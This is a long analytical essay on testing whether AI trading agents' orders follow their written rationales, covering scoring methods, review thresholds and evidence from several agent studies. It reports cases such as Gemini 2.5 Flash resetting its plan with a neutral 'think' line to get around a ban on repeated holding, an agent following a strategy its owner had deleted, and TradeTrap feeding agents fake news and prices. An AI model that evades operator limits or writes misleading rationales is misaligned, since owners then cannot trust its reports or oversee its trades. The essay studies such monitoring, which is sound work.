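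Barton and colleagues had this problem with a different kind of alarm. They had a small language model process each agent's prompt together with its order, and used the model's internal state to predict which positions the exchange would liquidate. Only 3.2% of positions were liquidated. When the system flagged the riskiest 10%, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, but only 11.1% of its flags were correct, which is still about three and a half times the rate expected from flagging positions at random.

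A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both checkers have the error rates above and an order is flagged only when they agree, about 8 real mismatches and 2 or 3 false alarms remain, so 77% of the flagged orders are real mismatches. If the second checker repeats half of the first one's false alarms, that share falls to 25%.

Language models seem to make the same mistakes as each other. When five models read GPT-5.2's explanations in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, their predictions were wrong about 18% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.02% of cases, but they were all wrong on 7.7%. An ambiguous rationale could easily mislead every checker on a panel in the same way.

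### Setting the threshold

Fellegi and Sunter, who formalised record matching in 1969, used two thresholds. A program accepts pairs of records that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. Binette and Steorts explain that, for any two chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the person to check. Someone testing a trading agent could likewise sort cases into consistent, inconsistent, and worth a person's reading.

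The base rate determines how low the lower threshold needs to be. Suppose an agent ignores its rationale and follows its habits on 1% of orders. An order then has to score −6.6 bits for an even chance that the agent ignored its rationale, and −9.8 bits for a 90% chance. Going short after writing "long" scores only −3.5 bits in the earlier table. If the 2% of exceptions in that table come from misread texts, the odds are still about 9 to 1 that the extractor made a mistake, so someone should read the rationale before concluding that the agent ignored it.

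These thresholds are reliable only if the probabilities behind them are accurate. Binette and Steorts point out that error rates in record matching often differ from what the theory predicts, and that when officials matched the 1990 US census with a follow-up survey, they set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Later researchers used pairs that people had already classified. A trading tester can do the same with a sample of hand-labelled orders, and can add artificial mismatches by reversing the direction or multiplying the size of real orders.

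The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose it costs $5 for someone to read a flagged rationale, and catching a real mismatch saves $200. Reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real mismatch is above 2.5%, so the owner should read all the alarms in the 1% example, even though 85% of them are false. If the software instead blocked every flagged order, and blocking a good order cost $50, the chance would have to be above 20%, so the 15% chance in this example would be too low to justify automatic blocking.

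## How closely have agents' orders followed their stated reasons?

Researchers have tested only parts of this method on trading agents. In the largest test of direction, agents' orders followed their written plans moderately well. Most of the evidence on order size concerns the owner's instructions rather than the agent's own reasons. Agents kept to their exit plans when software placed the exit orders, but models sometimes misread or overrode plans they had to carry out themselves.

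### Direction in a simulated market

The test of direction comes from Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading*, which used fourteen language models. Some of its markets had 20 agents running on one model, and others had 24 agents split between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares of a single stock, then traded for 20 rounds without borrowing or selling short. The stock was worth 14 units throughout, and the prompt gave the agents this value.

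The word count described earlier scored each plan as +1 for buying, −1 for selling or 0 for neither. Ouyang and Sui then checked whether the agent was a net buyer in the next round. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of net buying by 20.5 percentage points. The figure was 16.7 points for a second file, in which agents recorded lessons from earlier rounds.

Suppose an agent is a net buyer in 50% of rounds after a neutral plan. The estimate then implies about 70% after a bullish plan and 30% after a bearish one. If neutral plans are rare, guessing the agent's direction from its plan would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the scoring system above, each match would be worth about half a bit.

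The true link is probably stronger, because counting words is a crude way to read a plan. "Buy below 13, sell above 15" is precise but scores zero, and sensible plans might often look like this when everyone knows the stock is worth 14. Misreadings also shrink the estimate. If half the plans were bullish and half bearish, and the count got a quarter of them backwards, a true effect of 41 points would be measured as 20.5.

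The agents also had good reasons to depart from their plans. The test compares the plan an agent saved at the end of one round with its orders in the next, which it places after seeing a new price. An agent that planned to buy at 13 shouldn't necessarily buy at 18, and an agent that has spent its cash can't buy at all.

This comparison does at least use orders written after the plan, because it takes them from the next round. According to the paper's main text, agents update their plans before they trade, but in the appendix's response format, the update comes after the orders. If the appendix is right, a plan could simply describe orders the agent had already written in the same response.

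The plans also predicted the agents' price forecasts, although the link was weaker for the near future. After Ouyang and Sui controlled for differences between rounds and simulations, bullish plans still went with higher forecasts ten rounds ahead, but the link was no longer statistically significant for the shortest forecast they tested. Forecasts did not fully account for the orders. At the same average forecast, agents were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be net sellers if the price was above what they had paid.

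### Do agents act on their beliefs more than people do?

Ouyang and Sui argue that their agents act on their forecasts much more readily than human investors do. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2019), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues found that people put only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio into stocks for each extra percentage point of return they expected. The Merton share formula implies an increase of about 16 points, given a risk aversion of 2.5 and a volatility of 16%.

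Ouyang and Sui measured the chance that an agent was a net buyer, which rose by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of return the agent forecast over its shortest horizon. The other study measured a share of a portfolio, which can't be compared with a chance of buying, so these figures don't show that the agents acted on their beliefs more than people did.

The agents also had to respond every round, while a person can ignore an investment account for months. In the published 2021 version of their study, Giglio and colleagues found that changes in people's beliefs did not predict when they traded, but when people did trade, their beliefs affected both the direction and the size of the trade. A fairer comparison would therefore look only at times when people traded and use the same measure for people and agents.

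### Does the plan cause the order?

Ouyang and Sui call the text "a primary, causal driver" of the agents' trading. Their regressions don't establish this, because prices can affect both the text and the order. The regressions control for each agent's usual behavior, the round number and the simulation, but not for recent prices in a particular market.

The study also included an experiment in which the researchers changed the agents' instructions. Telling every agent to chase rising prices made bubbles larger, and telling them to focus on the stock's underlying value made bubbles smaller. This is good evidence that instructions affect trading, but the instructions could have changed the plans and the orders separately, so the experiment doesn't show that the plans led to the orders.

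In an experiment outside finance, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*). They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model committed to a move in its text. In all but one of these, the preference had settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

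So the sentence "I will go left" usually came after the model had settled on going left. The reasoning as a whole still had a strong effect. When the researchers pasted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model gave the move matching the pasted text a probability of 60–67% and its original move 13–17%. Adding one sentence in favor of the model's second choice always changed its move when its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%. When its confidence was at least 95%, the added sentence changed the move 62.5% of the time.

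Okcu and colleagues also give three examples in which the model chose to walk into a wall after correctly answering a separate question about whether the wall was there. A trading agent could similarly report correctly that it has no cash left and still try to buy.

These results make it plausible that a trading agent's plan affects its orders, but they come from a grid, which is very different from a market. We could test this in Ouyang and Sui's market by editing the saved plan between rounds, without changing the prices or instructions, and checking whether the orders change.

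### Owners' instructions in two fleets

Barton and colleagues have much more data, but most of their results compare orders with what the owner wrote or set, not with the agent's rationale. Of their two systems, DX Terminal Pro traded real cryptocurrency, while the Hyperliquid fleet mostly used simulated accounts that started with $10,000 and traded at live prices. A small part of that fleet, with 5,035 fills, used real money. Almost all the active agents in both systems ran on Qwen models, so other models might behave differently.

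The rank correlation of 0.836 between the leverage Hyperliquid owners named and the leverage their agents used therefore measures how well the agents obeyed their owners. It compares only rankings, so it doesn't show that the agents used the amounts their owners named. If three owners asked for 2×, 5× and 10×, and their agents used 4×, 10× and 20×, the correlation would be 1.

An owner's text can also conflict with the owner's settings. In DX Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the sliders. Those on the lowest activity setting traded somewhat more if their owners' text insisted on trading, but still in only 3.95% of cycles. In the Hyperliquid fleet, agents often followed the text instead and traded far more often than their sliders called for. To predict how often an agent should trade, a tester would need to know the text, the settings, and which one takes priority.

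The Hyperliquid agents followed their owners on leverage but did not adjust it for the market's volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by market volatility. Median leverage was 5× in every group, although prices in the most volatile group were 5.7 times as volatile as in the calmest. If we scale their hourly figures up to a day, a typical price move would change the deposit behind a 5× position by about 8% in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile. The agents also took slightly larger positions in the more volatile markets.

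This is probably bad risk management, but it isn't necessarily inconsistent. An agent whose owner asks for 5× leverage should use 5× in any market. It would be inconsistent only if the agent had stated in its rationale that it would make smaller trades in volatile markets, and the study didn't check for that.

Stating the distance to liquidation in their own text didn't change the sizes that agents chose, and the agents that stated it had more liquidations. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents tended to state the distance when they were trading aggressively. That seems plausible, because agents weren't randomly assigned to state it and the risk was concentrated in one type of agent. Agents that followed momentum and had the highest trading-frequency setting held only about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. If they also stated the distance more often, that alone could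 explain much of the difference in liquidations.

Stating the distance to liquidation doesn't commit an agent to a position size. "Liquidation is 18% away" is true of both a $100 position and a $5,000 position at the same leverage. For the statement to be testable, the agent would have to add a rule, such as "I will not open a position if liquidation is less than 25% away."

The liquidation figures come mostly from paper accounts, and the software liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Real accounts with the same trades would have been liquidated earlier and more often.

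### What the agent sees and remembers

Which coins the agents traded depended heavily on which ones the software displayed. Each Hyperliquid agent saw a list of the three coins that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the highest trading volume. The listed coins made up about 9% of the market's roughly 100 contracts but 46.5% of the agents' entries.

Barton and colleagues compared coins on either side of the list's cut-off to separate the effect of the display from the effect of the price rise. The list included the third-biggest riser but not the fourth, although the two were in much the same market state. In the study's clearest causal result, agents picked the displayed coin 1.75 times as often as the other.

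A rationale such as "strong upward momentum" would fit the fourth coin as well as the third, so it may be true and consistent with the order without explaining why the agent chose that coin. The display should also affect how we score a match. If the nine displayed coins share 46.5% of entries equally, each has a baseline of about 5%, and a match on one of them scores at most 4.3 bits. The other 91 or so have a baseline of about 0.6% each, so a match on one of those scores up to 7.4 bits.

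Agents' reasons for choosing instruments can also be too narrow when they consider each stock separately. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that favored pairs of stocks that move closely together, but gave reasons about each stock by name. Each order could match its own rationale, but if the agent put 10% of its account into each stock in a pair, it would have something close to a single 20% bet. Checking orders one at a time would miss this.

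An agent can also keep following old instructions stored in its memory. One Hyperliquid agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Its orders may well have matched its stated reasons, since it cited the strategy it was following, but they didn't match the owner's current instructions. To find the mismatch, the owner would have had to compare the orders with those instructions too.

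### Exit plans

The best result for consistency comes from the same fleet, where about 83% of entries stated both a stop-loss and a profit target. Barton and colleagues examined 131 exits from positions with these orders attached and found none in which the agent abandoned its plan. If the exits were independent, we could be about 95% confident that the true abandonment rate was below 2.3%.

Much of the match between plans and exits is due to the software, because an attached stop-loss triggers whether or not the agent remembers it. The agents showed little other sign of tracking their plans, and all ten that the researchers sampled had empty journals. Software errors could also cause exits to differ from the plan when the agent had kept to it. In one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders, and a tester looking only at the text and the exits could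 easily have blamed the agents.

Nof1's trials show what can go wrong when a model has to interpret its own plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed positions early more often than the other models. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim" in an exit plan, referring to a moving average of recent prices, and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply it. A small Qwen 3 model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47, but that price is only 0.3% higher, and a 0.5% gain required about 4,486. The model identified the error in its reasoning, hesitated, and held the position instead of taking the profit.

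The Qwen case is hard to score because the stated exit price and percentage conflict. The stated price was 4,477.47, but the percentage implied selling at 4,486. A tester would have to accept either price or treat the exit as untestable.

Nof1 thinks more context might fix some of these problems. In the main competition, the prompt repeated each exit plan but gave the agent no record of its earlier decisions, so it could see an ambiguous phrase without the reasoning behind it.

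Another trial shows why it matters which text we test. Nof1 temporarily barred agents from holding more than three times in a row, and gave them a one-line "think" field and an action for setting a new plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then set a new plan, justified the change with a neutral line in the "think" field, and went back to holding. Its actions were consistent with the trace, but anyone who read only the "think" field would have thought the plan had really changed.

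Nof1 reports these as examples and doesn't say how often they happened. Its comparisons between models are also descriptive, but a few of them fit together:

- Qwen 3 reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. GPT-5 reported the lowest confidence.
- Qwen 3 set its stops and targets closest to the entry price. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 usually set theirs furthest away.
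- Grok 4 held its positions the longest in the trials before launch.

The exit-time formula would predict Grok's long holding times from its wide stops and targets. The link between confidence and size is weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing different models rather than different trades by the same model.

### Cited reasons, prompted traits and false information

Several other studies sound as though they measure consistency but mostly measure something else.

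In LiveTradeBench, 21 models managed portfolios for 50 trading days, and another language model labelled what they cited in their reasoning traces. They cited news most often, then past prices, then their current positions. We can't tell from these labels whether the orders followed the reasons, because an agent can cite news in every trace and still ignore it when trading.

*LiveTradeBench* includes two cases that compare reasons with portfolios. During a rally in technology stocks in August 2025, the models' average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% in four trading days, and GPT-4.1 wrote that it was increasing its exposure to Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. When prices dropped sharply on 10 October, most agents raised their cash holdings, and several wrote that they wanted protection against volatility. In both cases, the changes in cash were consistent with the stated reasons. But the researchers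 chose these cases because they were extreme, and the first compares one model's stated reason with the average cash holding of all 21 models.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents acted on personality traits written into their prompts. In a simulation of 2024, 32 agents traded five US stocks and decided every ten trading days whether to switch between two styles, one based on price patterns and the other on company accounts. For example, half the agents were prompted to be averse to losses, and the researchers checked whether those agents were more likely to keep their style after poor results.

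Loss aversion had the expected effect in all four models tested. A tendency to follow the crowd had a significant effect only in Qwen, and sensitivity to how well the other style was doing only in GPT-4o-mini. Sensitivity to mispriced shares had no significant effect in any model. The two single-model results could be due to chance, since 12 independent tests with no real effects would produce at least two significant results about 12% of the time. The measures seem able to detect these traits, because simple rule-based traders passed the tests for all four traits.

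The researchers assigned the traits, so this tests whether agents follow instructions. The agents explained each decision to switch or stay, but Li and colleagues didn't compare those explanations with the trades.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tampered with the information agents received. Their agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a replay of one October. Access to real news raised one agent's largest holding from 39% of its portfolio to 80%, and its return from 7.8% to 11.6%. When they added fake news, its largest holding was still 77%, but its return fell to 5.3%. In another test, they fed an agent false prices that crashed and then recovered. The agent bought during the fake crash and sold everything the next day.

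An agent like this could be consistent even while trading on events that never happened, because buying after a crash and selling after a recovery is a coherent plan. Yan and colleagues recorded the agents' reasoning but scored only returns and risk, so we don't know how often the orders matched the text.

Tampering with account data is harder for a tester to handle. If an agent wants 10% of its portfolio in a stock and already holds that much, but the software shows that it owns none, the agent will buy another 10% and end up with 20%. The order matches the agent's rationale given the data it saw, but the final position doesn't, so the tester needs to keep both that data and the true figures.

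*AStockArena* (2026) comes closer to a full audit. It compares what agents report with the orders they submit and the trades that go through. For example, an agent might report buying a million shares but order only 100,000. It also checks whether agents address important evidence and correctly track their own positions, cash and profits. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% had at least one gap, and the rate ranged from 52% to 91% across models.

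An agent that ignored an important news story would count as having a gap even if it placed exactly the orders it said it would, so the 73% figure is not the rate of mismatch between text and orders.

### Which features have been measured

The table lists what each study compared and which of five order features it covered: direction, instrument, size, entry time and holding period.

| Study | Text | Compared with | Features covered |
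| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and Sui | Agent's plan | Net buying in the next round | Direction |
| Barton and colleagues | Owner's instructions | Leverage and trading frequency | Size, entry time |
| Barton and colleagues | Agent's liquidation distance | Position size and liquidations | Size |
| Barton and colleagues | Agent's stop-loss and target | 131 exits | Holding period |
| Nof1 | Agent's exit plan | Later decisions, as examples | Holding period |
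| *LiveTradeBench* | Agent's reasons | Changes in cash, in two cases | Direction |
| *AStockArena* | Agent's report | Orders and completed trades | Size, within a combined score |
| Li and colleagues | Traits in the prompt | Changes of trading style | None |
| Yan and colleagues | None | Returns and risk | None |
| Okcu and colleagues | Agent's reasoning | Moves in a grid | None |

None of these studies gives a separate score for whether agents bought the instrument their thesis implied. Ouyang and Sui's market had only one stock, and the experiment with the displayed list didn't use the agents' text. The evidence on entry time covers only how often owners wanted their agents to trade, not whether an agent with an urgent thesis acted quickly.

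Evidence on order size is also limited. Agents tend to use more leverage when their owners ask for more, but we don't know whether they buy more when their own stated probability or expected gain is higher. The evidence on holding periods covers stops and targets, but not horizons such as "until Thursday's earnings".

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because researchers read the text in different ways. Ouyang and Sui counted words, which makes any real link look weaker, as the phrase parser did in the poker study. A stop-loss is a number, so the 131 exits needed little interpretation.

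The delay between text and order also matters, partly because a model may choose differently each time it runs. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 trading situations three times each, requiring a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its coin or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. The researchers note that several trades can fit the same loose strategy, so these changes weren't necessarily mistakes.

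This could make a model like Qwen score highly on the order it places alongside its stated reasons and badly on later orders. If it writes "buy ethereum" and places the order in the same response, the two will probably match, because that text is in its context when it writes the order. If we ask it again five minutes later without showing it that text, it may well pick another coin.

The number of steps between the analysis and the order may also matter. *TrustTrade* (2026), which studies trading systems made of several language-model agents, attributes some of their instability to weak commitment to evidence from earlier steps. Its remedy, having agents agree on which information is credible, made their final actions more consistent with the earlier steps.

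Sometimes the researchers' software creates the mismatch. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of how groups of agents can go wrong under hostile influence, drew each agent's action at random from the model's probabilities, separately from the agent's written answer. When agents' rationales were visible to others, the action contradicted the argument in 27.2% of decisions. If a model gives one of two options a 55% probability, this method will pick the other 45% of the time, however good the model's argument was.

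In 11% of those decisions, the software then had the model write a new rationale to fit the action. A tester who saw only the final log would see rationales that matched the actions, even though the model wrote them after the choice was made.

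## How do vague and hedged rationales escape scoring?

An agent can avoid contradicting its rationale by writing one that fits any order. Suppose it owns 100 shares and writes, "The long-term outlook is good but risks remain, so I may add or trim as conditions evolve." It can then buy 50 shares, sell 50 or do nothing, and each choice will match the rationale. The agent may not be trying to evade scoring, since plenty of ordinary market commentary is just as vague.

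### Common forms of vagueness

| Form | Example | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No horizon | "Bitcoin will get back to $120,000." | A date, so no exit is ever too late |
| No size | "I am adding some Nvidia." | An amount, so 1 share fits as well as 1,000 |
| Reasons for both sides | "Momentum is strong, but the price looks stretched." | A decision about which reason matters more |
| Unobservable condition | "I will sell if the story changes." | An event that a tester could look up |
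| Open options | "I may add or trim." | A direction |
| Stock phrase | "This trade balances risk and reward." | Anything specific to this order |
| Plan rewritten every cycle | "New plan: hold for now." | A commitment that lasts beyond the next order |

Most vague rationales are vague about only some fields of the order. We can still check "I am adding some Nvidia" for direction and instrument, but not for size. A tester should record which fields are vague instead of discarding the whole rationale.

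Giving reasons for both sides is often good analysis, as long as the agent reaches a conclusion. An agent that writes "Momentum is strong but the price looks stretched, so I will buy half my usual amount" weighs the same two reasons and makes a prediction that is easy to test. Ratings of reasoning quality can miss whether the agent reached a conclusion. Huang and colleagues use a language model to grade trading agents on their logic, evidence, causal claims and treatment of alternatives, and to flag "premature certainty". None of the four grades measures how many orders the reasoning rules out, so a balanced rationale with no conclusion could still score well.

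Stock phrases are common in companies' forecasts too. *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) divides the statements that accompany earnings forecasts into verifiable ones and "soft talk". Managers added soft talk about equally often to good news and bad news, so it wouldn't help anyone guess which kind a forecast contained. We can run the same check on an agent. If "balances risk and reward" appears beside half of its purchases and half of its sales, the phrase doesn't help us predict whether the agent is buying or selling.

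CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Cautions Accompanying Investment Predictions* (2023) similarly complains that the warnings companies attach to their predictions often add little to what investors should already know. A trading agent's equivalent might be "prices could move against this position."

### Measuring what a rationale rules out

We can score vagueness in bits, as before, by asking what share of the agent's usual orders a rationale excludes. If the order matches, the rationale earns:

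bits = log₂( 1 / (1 − share excluded) )

A rationale that excludes 90% of baseline orders scores 3.3 bits when matched, and one that excludes 5% scores 0.07 bits. About 45 matches of the second kind equal one of the first.

If we allow for slips on 2% of orders, we can score mismatches as well:

| Baseline orders excluded | Match | Mismatch | Average score at a 98% match rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
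| 90% | +3.29 | −5.49 | +3.12 |
| 50% | +0.97 | −4.64 | +0.86 |
| 5% | +0.04 | −1.32 | +0.02 |

On this measure, the most precise rationales score more than 100 times as much as the vaguest, so an agent gains a lot by being specific. It gains nothing on the match rate, which is the same in every row.

A rationale should score only for ruling out orders that the agent might send. "I will not buy more than 10,000 bitcoin" scores zero because an agent with $10,000 would not place any of the infinitely many orders it rules out.

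To catch plans rewritten every cycle, the tester has to choose in advance how far ahead to test predictions, perhaps one day, and compare each order with what the agent wrote the day before. Suppose the agent usually closes 60% of its positions within a day. "I will hold until tomorrow" rules out that 60% and scores 1.3 bits if the agent does hold. "Hold for now" scores zero because it rules out nothing a day ahead.

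### Measuring disagreement between readers

To calculate the excluded share, we need to know which orders a rationale allows, and readers may disagree about that. If an agent writes "a modest position", one reader might accept 1–3% of the account and another 5–10%.

US intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but a senior reader at the State Department had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

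Kent responded with a table that gave numerical odds for five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. An earlier version had eleven phrases, but the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on getting everyone to adopt it.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on phrases like these. The analysts agreed much more on some phrases than on others:

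| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Respondents disagreed about whether or how to quantify words for size and time, which matters for trading because an order needs both. 36% thought "substantial" could not be given a number, and 47% thought the same of "considerable". Most thought "next few years" was measurable, but they split between two to three years, two to four, and two to five.

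Some of the apparent agreement on "may" could be agreement that the word means very little. If someone marked a range of answers, Wark recorded the average, so a reader who thought "may" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. Similarly, every reader will agree that "I may add or trim" allows almost anything. We therefore need to measure both how much readers disagree about a rationale and the share of orders it excludes.

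One way to combine several readers' interpretations of a rationale is to accept an order if it fits at least one of them. Suppose three readers each choose a range that excludes 80% of the agent's usual order sizes. If they all choose the same range, a match is worth 2.3 bits. If their ranges differ so much that together they exclude only 40%, a match is worth 0.7 bits. The readers should work separately, and if they are language models, they should be different models.

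*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that people differ substantially in how much uncertainty they see in a model's hedged answers. The paper suggests representing a hedge as a distribution instead of a single number, which would let a tester keep this disagreement in the score.

Even a word with an agreed meaning can be consistent with very different orders. If an agent calls an event "probable" in Kent's sense, its probability is between 63% and 87%. When the contract costs $0.60, full Kelly sizing over that range stakes between 7.5% and 67.5% of the account. When the contract costs $0.70, we can't tell whether the agent should buy.

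A program that converts words into numbers also needs a rule for stacked hedges. Given "I believe it is likely", it might treat each hedge as 75% and multiply them to get 56%. Kent argues that "likely" alone should set the odds, because writers add "we believe" out of modesty and almost never mean to change the probability.

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems by asking for a number and setting a deadline and a way to settle the answer before anyone forecasts. For example, readers would find little to disagree about in the question "Will bitcoin trade at $111,000 on Hyperliquid before noon on Friday?"

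### Why counting hedges doesn't work

A rationale is vague when it rules out few orders, and counting words like "probably" and "might" is a poor way to measure that. "Bitcoin will probably pass $111,000 by Friday, so I will buy about 0.6" rules out most orders despite its two hedges. Very few are ruled out by "I am absolutely certain that bitcoin is a great asset", which has no hedges.

A language model's hedges are also a poor guide to its confidence. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), earlier studies found that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. In one of those studies, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% and stayed high however good or bad their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that the uncertainty models express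 in writing often doesn't match their internal confidence.

Hedging can change for reasons unrelated to the trade. *AI Analyst* (2025) counted words such as "potentially" and "possibly" in market reports that language models wrote from price data. When the data came from real stock indices, GPT-4o hedged more as the dates approached and passed the end of its training data. With synthetic prices, no model showed a clear trend. If trading rationales follow the same pattern, an agent might write more confidently on replayed historical data than in live trading, so testers should measure vagueness again once the agent goes live.

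Some human hedging is habit. Dzielinski, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *CEO Clarity*, compared chief executives' prepared remarks with their answers to questions on the same earnings calls. Some executives consistently used words like "maybe" and "approximately" more often than others, and this habit was only very weakly linked to uncertainty about their companies. Share prices moved less in response to the vaguer speakers' calls.

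Hedging in written reports may be informative. Kim (2018) found that US companies with more volatile businesses used more uncertain words in their annual reports. Outside analysts also made more accurate forecasts when reports used more of these words. Treating every "might" in a rationale as padding would therefore be a mistake. A tester could check whether the agent hedges more when its market is more volatile.

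### Why the match rate needs coverage beside it

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 orders, 400 of them have testable rationales, and 380 of those 400 orders match their rationales. The match rate is 95%, but it excludes the other 600 orders. If we could test those too, the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 38% to 98%.

The 600 orders we can't test may well differ from the 400 we can. An agent might describe routine purchases precisely and become vague when it departs from its usual strategy. Vagueness can also hide mistakes. If the agent had written vague rationales for the 20 orders that failed, its match rate would have risen to 100%, while its coverage, the share of orders we can test, would have fallen only from 40% to 38%.

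A second agent has 900 testable rationales and a match rate of 90%. That rate makes it look worse than the first agent, but 810 of its orders match, and its true rate must be between 81% and 91%.

The same calculation applies when a program can't read the text. In Wang's poker study, 38% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses had no readable decision. The measured mismatch rate among the rest was 1.4%, so the true rate across all responses could be anywhere from 0.9% to 39%, though a rate near the top of that range is very unlikely.

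Hong and Roth's experiment on self-explanations shows how much coverage can change the result. A language model judged whether it could predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, and then made its predictions. On questions that added background facts, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations had these effects:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the judge thought it could predict | 67.4% | 94.8% |
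| Accuracy on those questions | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Correct predictions, out of all questions | 60.3% | 81.8% |

With the explanations, the judge could answer many more questions and made far more correct predictions overall. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell by about three points, so that figure alone would make the explanations look harmful.

Coverage should also be broken down by order size and market conditions. Here is how the first agent's 1,000 orders might look:

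| Orders | Number | Testable | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 each | 800 | 390 | 49% |
| $5,000 each | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| On calm days | 700 | 385 | 55% |
| On turbulent days | 300 | 15 | 5% |

Overall coverage is 40%, but the testable orders account for only about 8% of the money traded. Even if all ten testable large orders match, we can be 95% confident only that the match rate for large orders is above 74%, and only if the ten are independent and typical of the rest. The owner would know very little about the trades most likely to lose serious money, despite knowing a lot about the agent's small trades on quiet days.

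### Required fields

The most obvious remedy is to make the agent fill in a size, a horizon and an invalidation condition before each trade. Scientists have tried something similar with preregistration, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they can't adjust the plans to fit the results.

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 plans written in a loose format with 52 written on a form with 26 questions. They scored each plan from 0 to 3 on how well it restricted 29 choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data. The median score was 0.57 for the loose format and 0.81 for the form, so the form helped but left most choices open.

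The form worked best where it included a specific question. For example, the average score for stating how the researchers would draw conclusions from their statistics rose from 0.17 to 1.08. But pairs of scorers agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses a plan contained, and the form didn't improve this. Researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to choose the form.

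A plan usually had to rule out alternatives explicitly to get a 3, with words like "we will only use". Trading forms need such wording too, because "I will buy 20 shares on Monday" doesn't rule out buying another 20 on Tuesday, whereas "I will place no other orders in this share before Thursday" does.

A common objection is that required fields fill up with boilerplate, and there is good evidence for this from hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million cases in which prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode a drug warning. The software required them to pick a reason from a menu. They picked "physician approved override" in 43% of cases and "no overridden reason selected" in 38%. They typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries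 were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

In another study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44% of 496 overrides, more often than any other reason. Reviewers judged about a third of the overrides inappropriate.

Boilerplate doesn't prove that a decision was bad, though. Alsaidan and colleagues had pharmacists review 307 of the overrides, and the pharmacists judged 79% to be appropriate, even though the stated reasons were useless as records.

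Fatigue won't affect how a language model fills in forms, but its boilerplate will be harder to spot than gibberish like "Gjgfh". For example, "I will exit if market structure deteriorates materially" looks like a proper invalidation condition but rules out very little. The tester should therefore score each field by what it rules out, so that boilerplate scores zero. The tester can also swap conditions between unrelated trades and ask readers which ones are out of place. If they can't tell, the conditions are probably boilerplate.

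An agent can fill in a field without using it, as the Hyperliquid agents did with their liquidation distances. Asking for reasons can also change decisions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between risky options with and without explanations. Giving a one-sentence explanation made most of the conversational models choose more like a rational decision-maker, while a full mathematical explanation often did less well than the short one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, both kinds of explanation made the choices less rational. An owner who adds fields should measure the agent's baseline again.

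### Ranges and honest uncertainty

A more serious objection is that honest uncertainty is vague too. Markets are hard to predict, and an agent shouldn't have to claim more certainty than it has.

An agent can be unsure about the price and still be definite about its orders, which it controls. It might write, "I have no idea whether the shares will rise or fall on Thursday's results, so I will hold none overnight." The agent has no view on which way the price will move, but any position at Thursday's close would contradict its statement.

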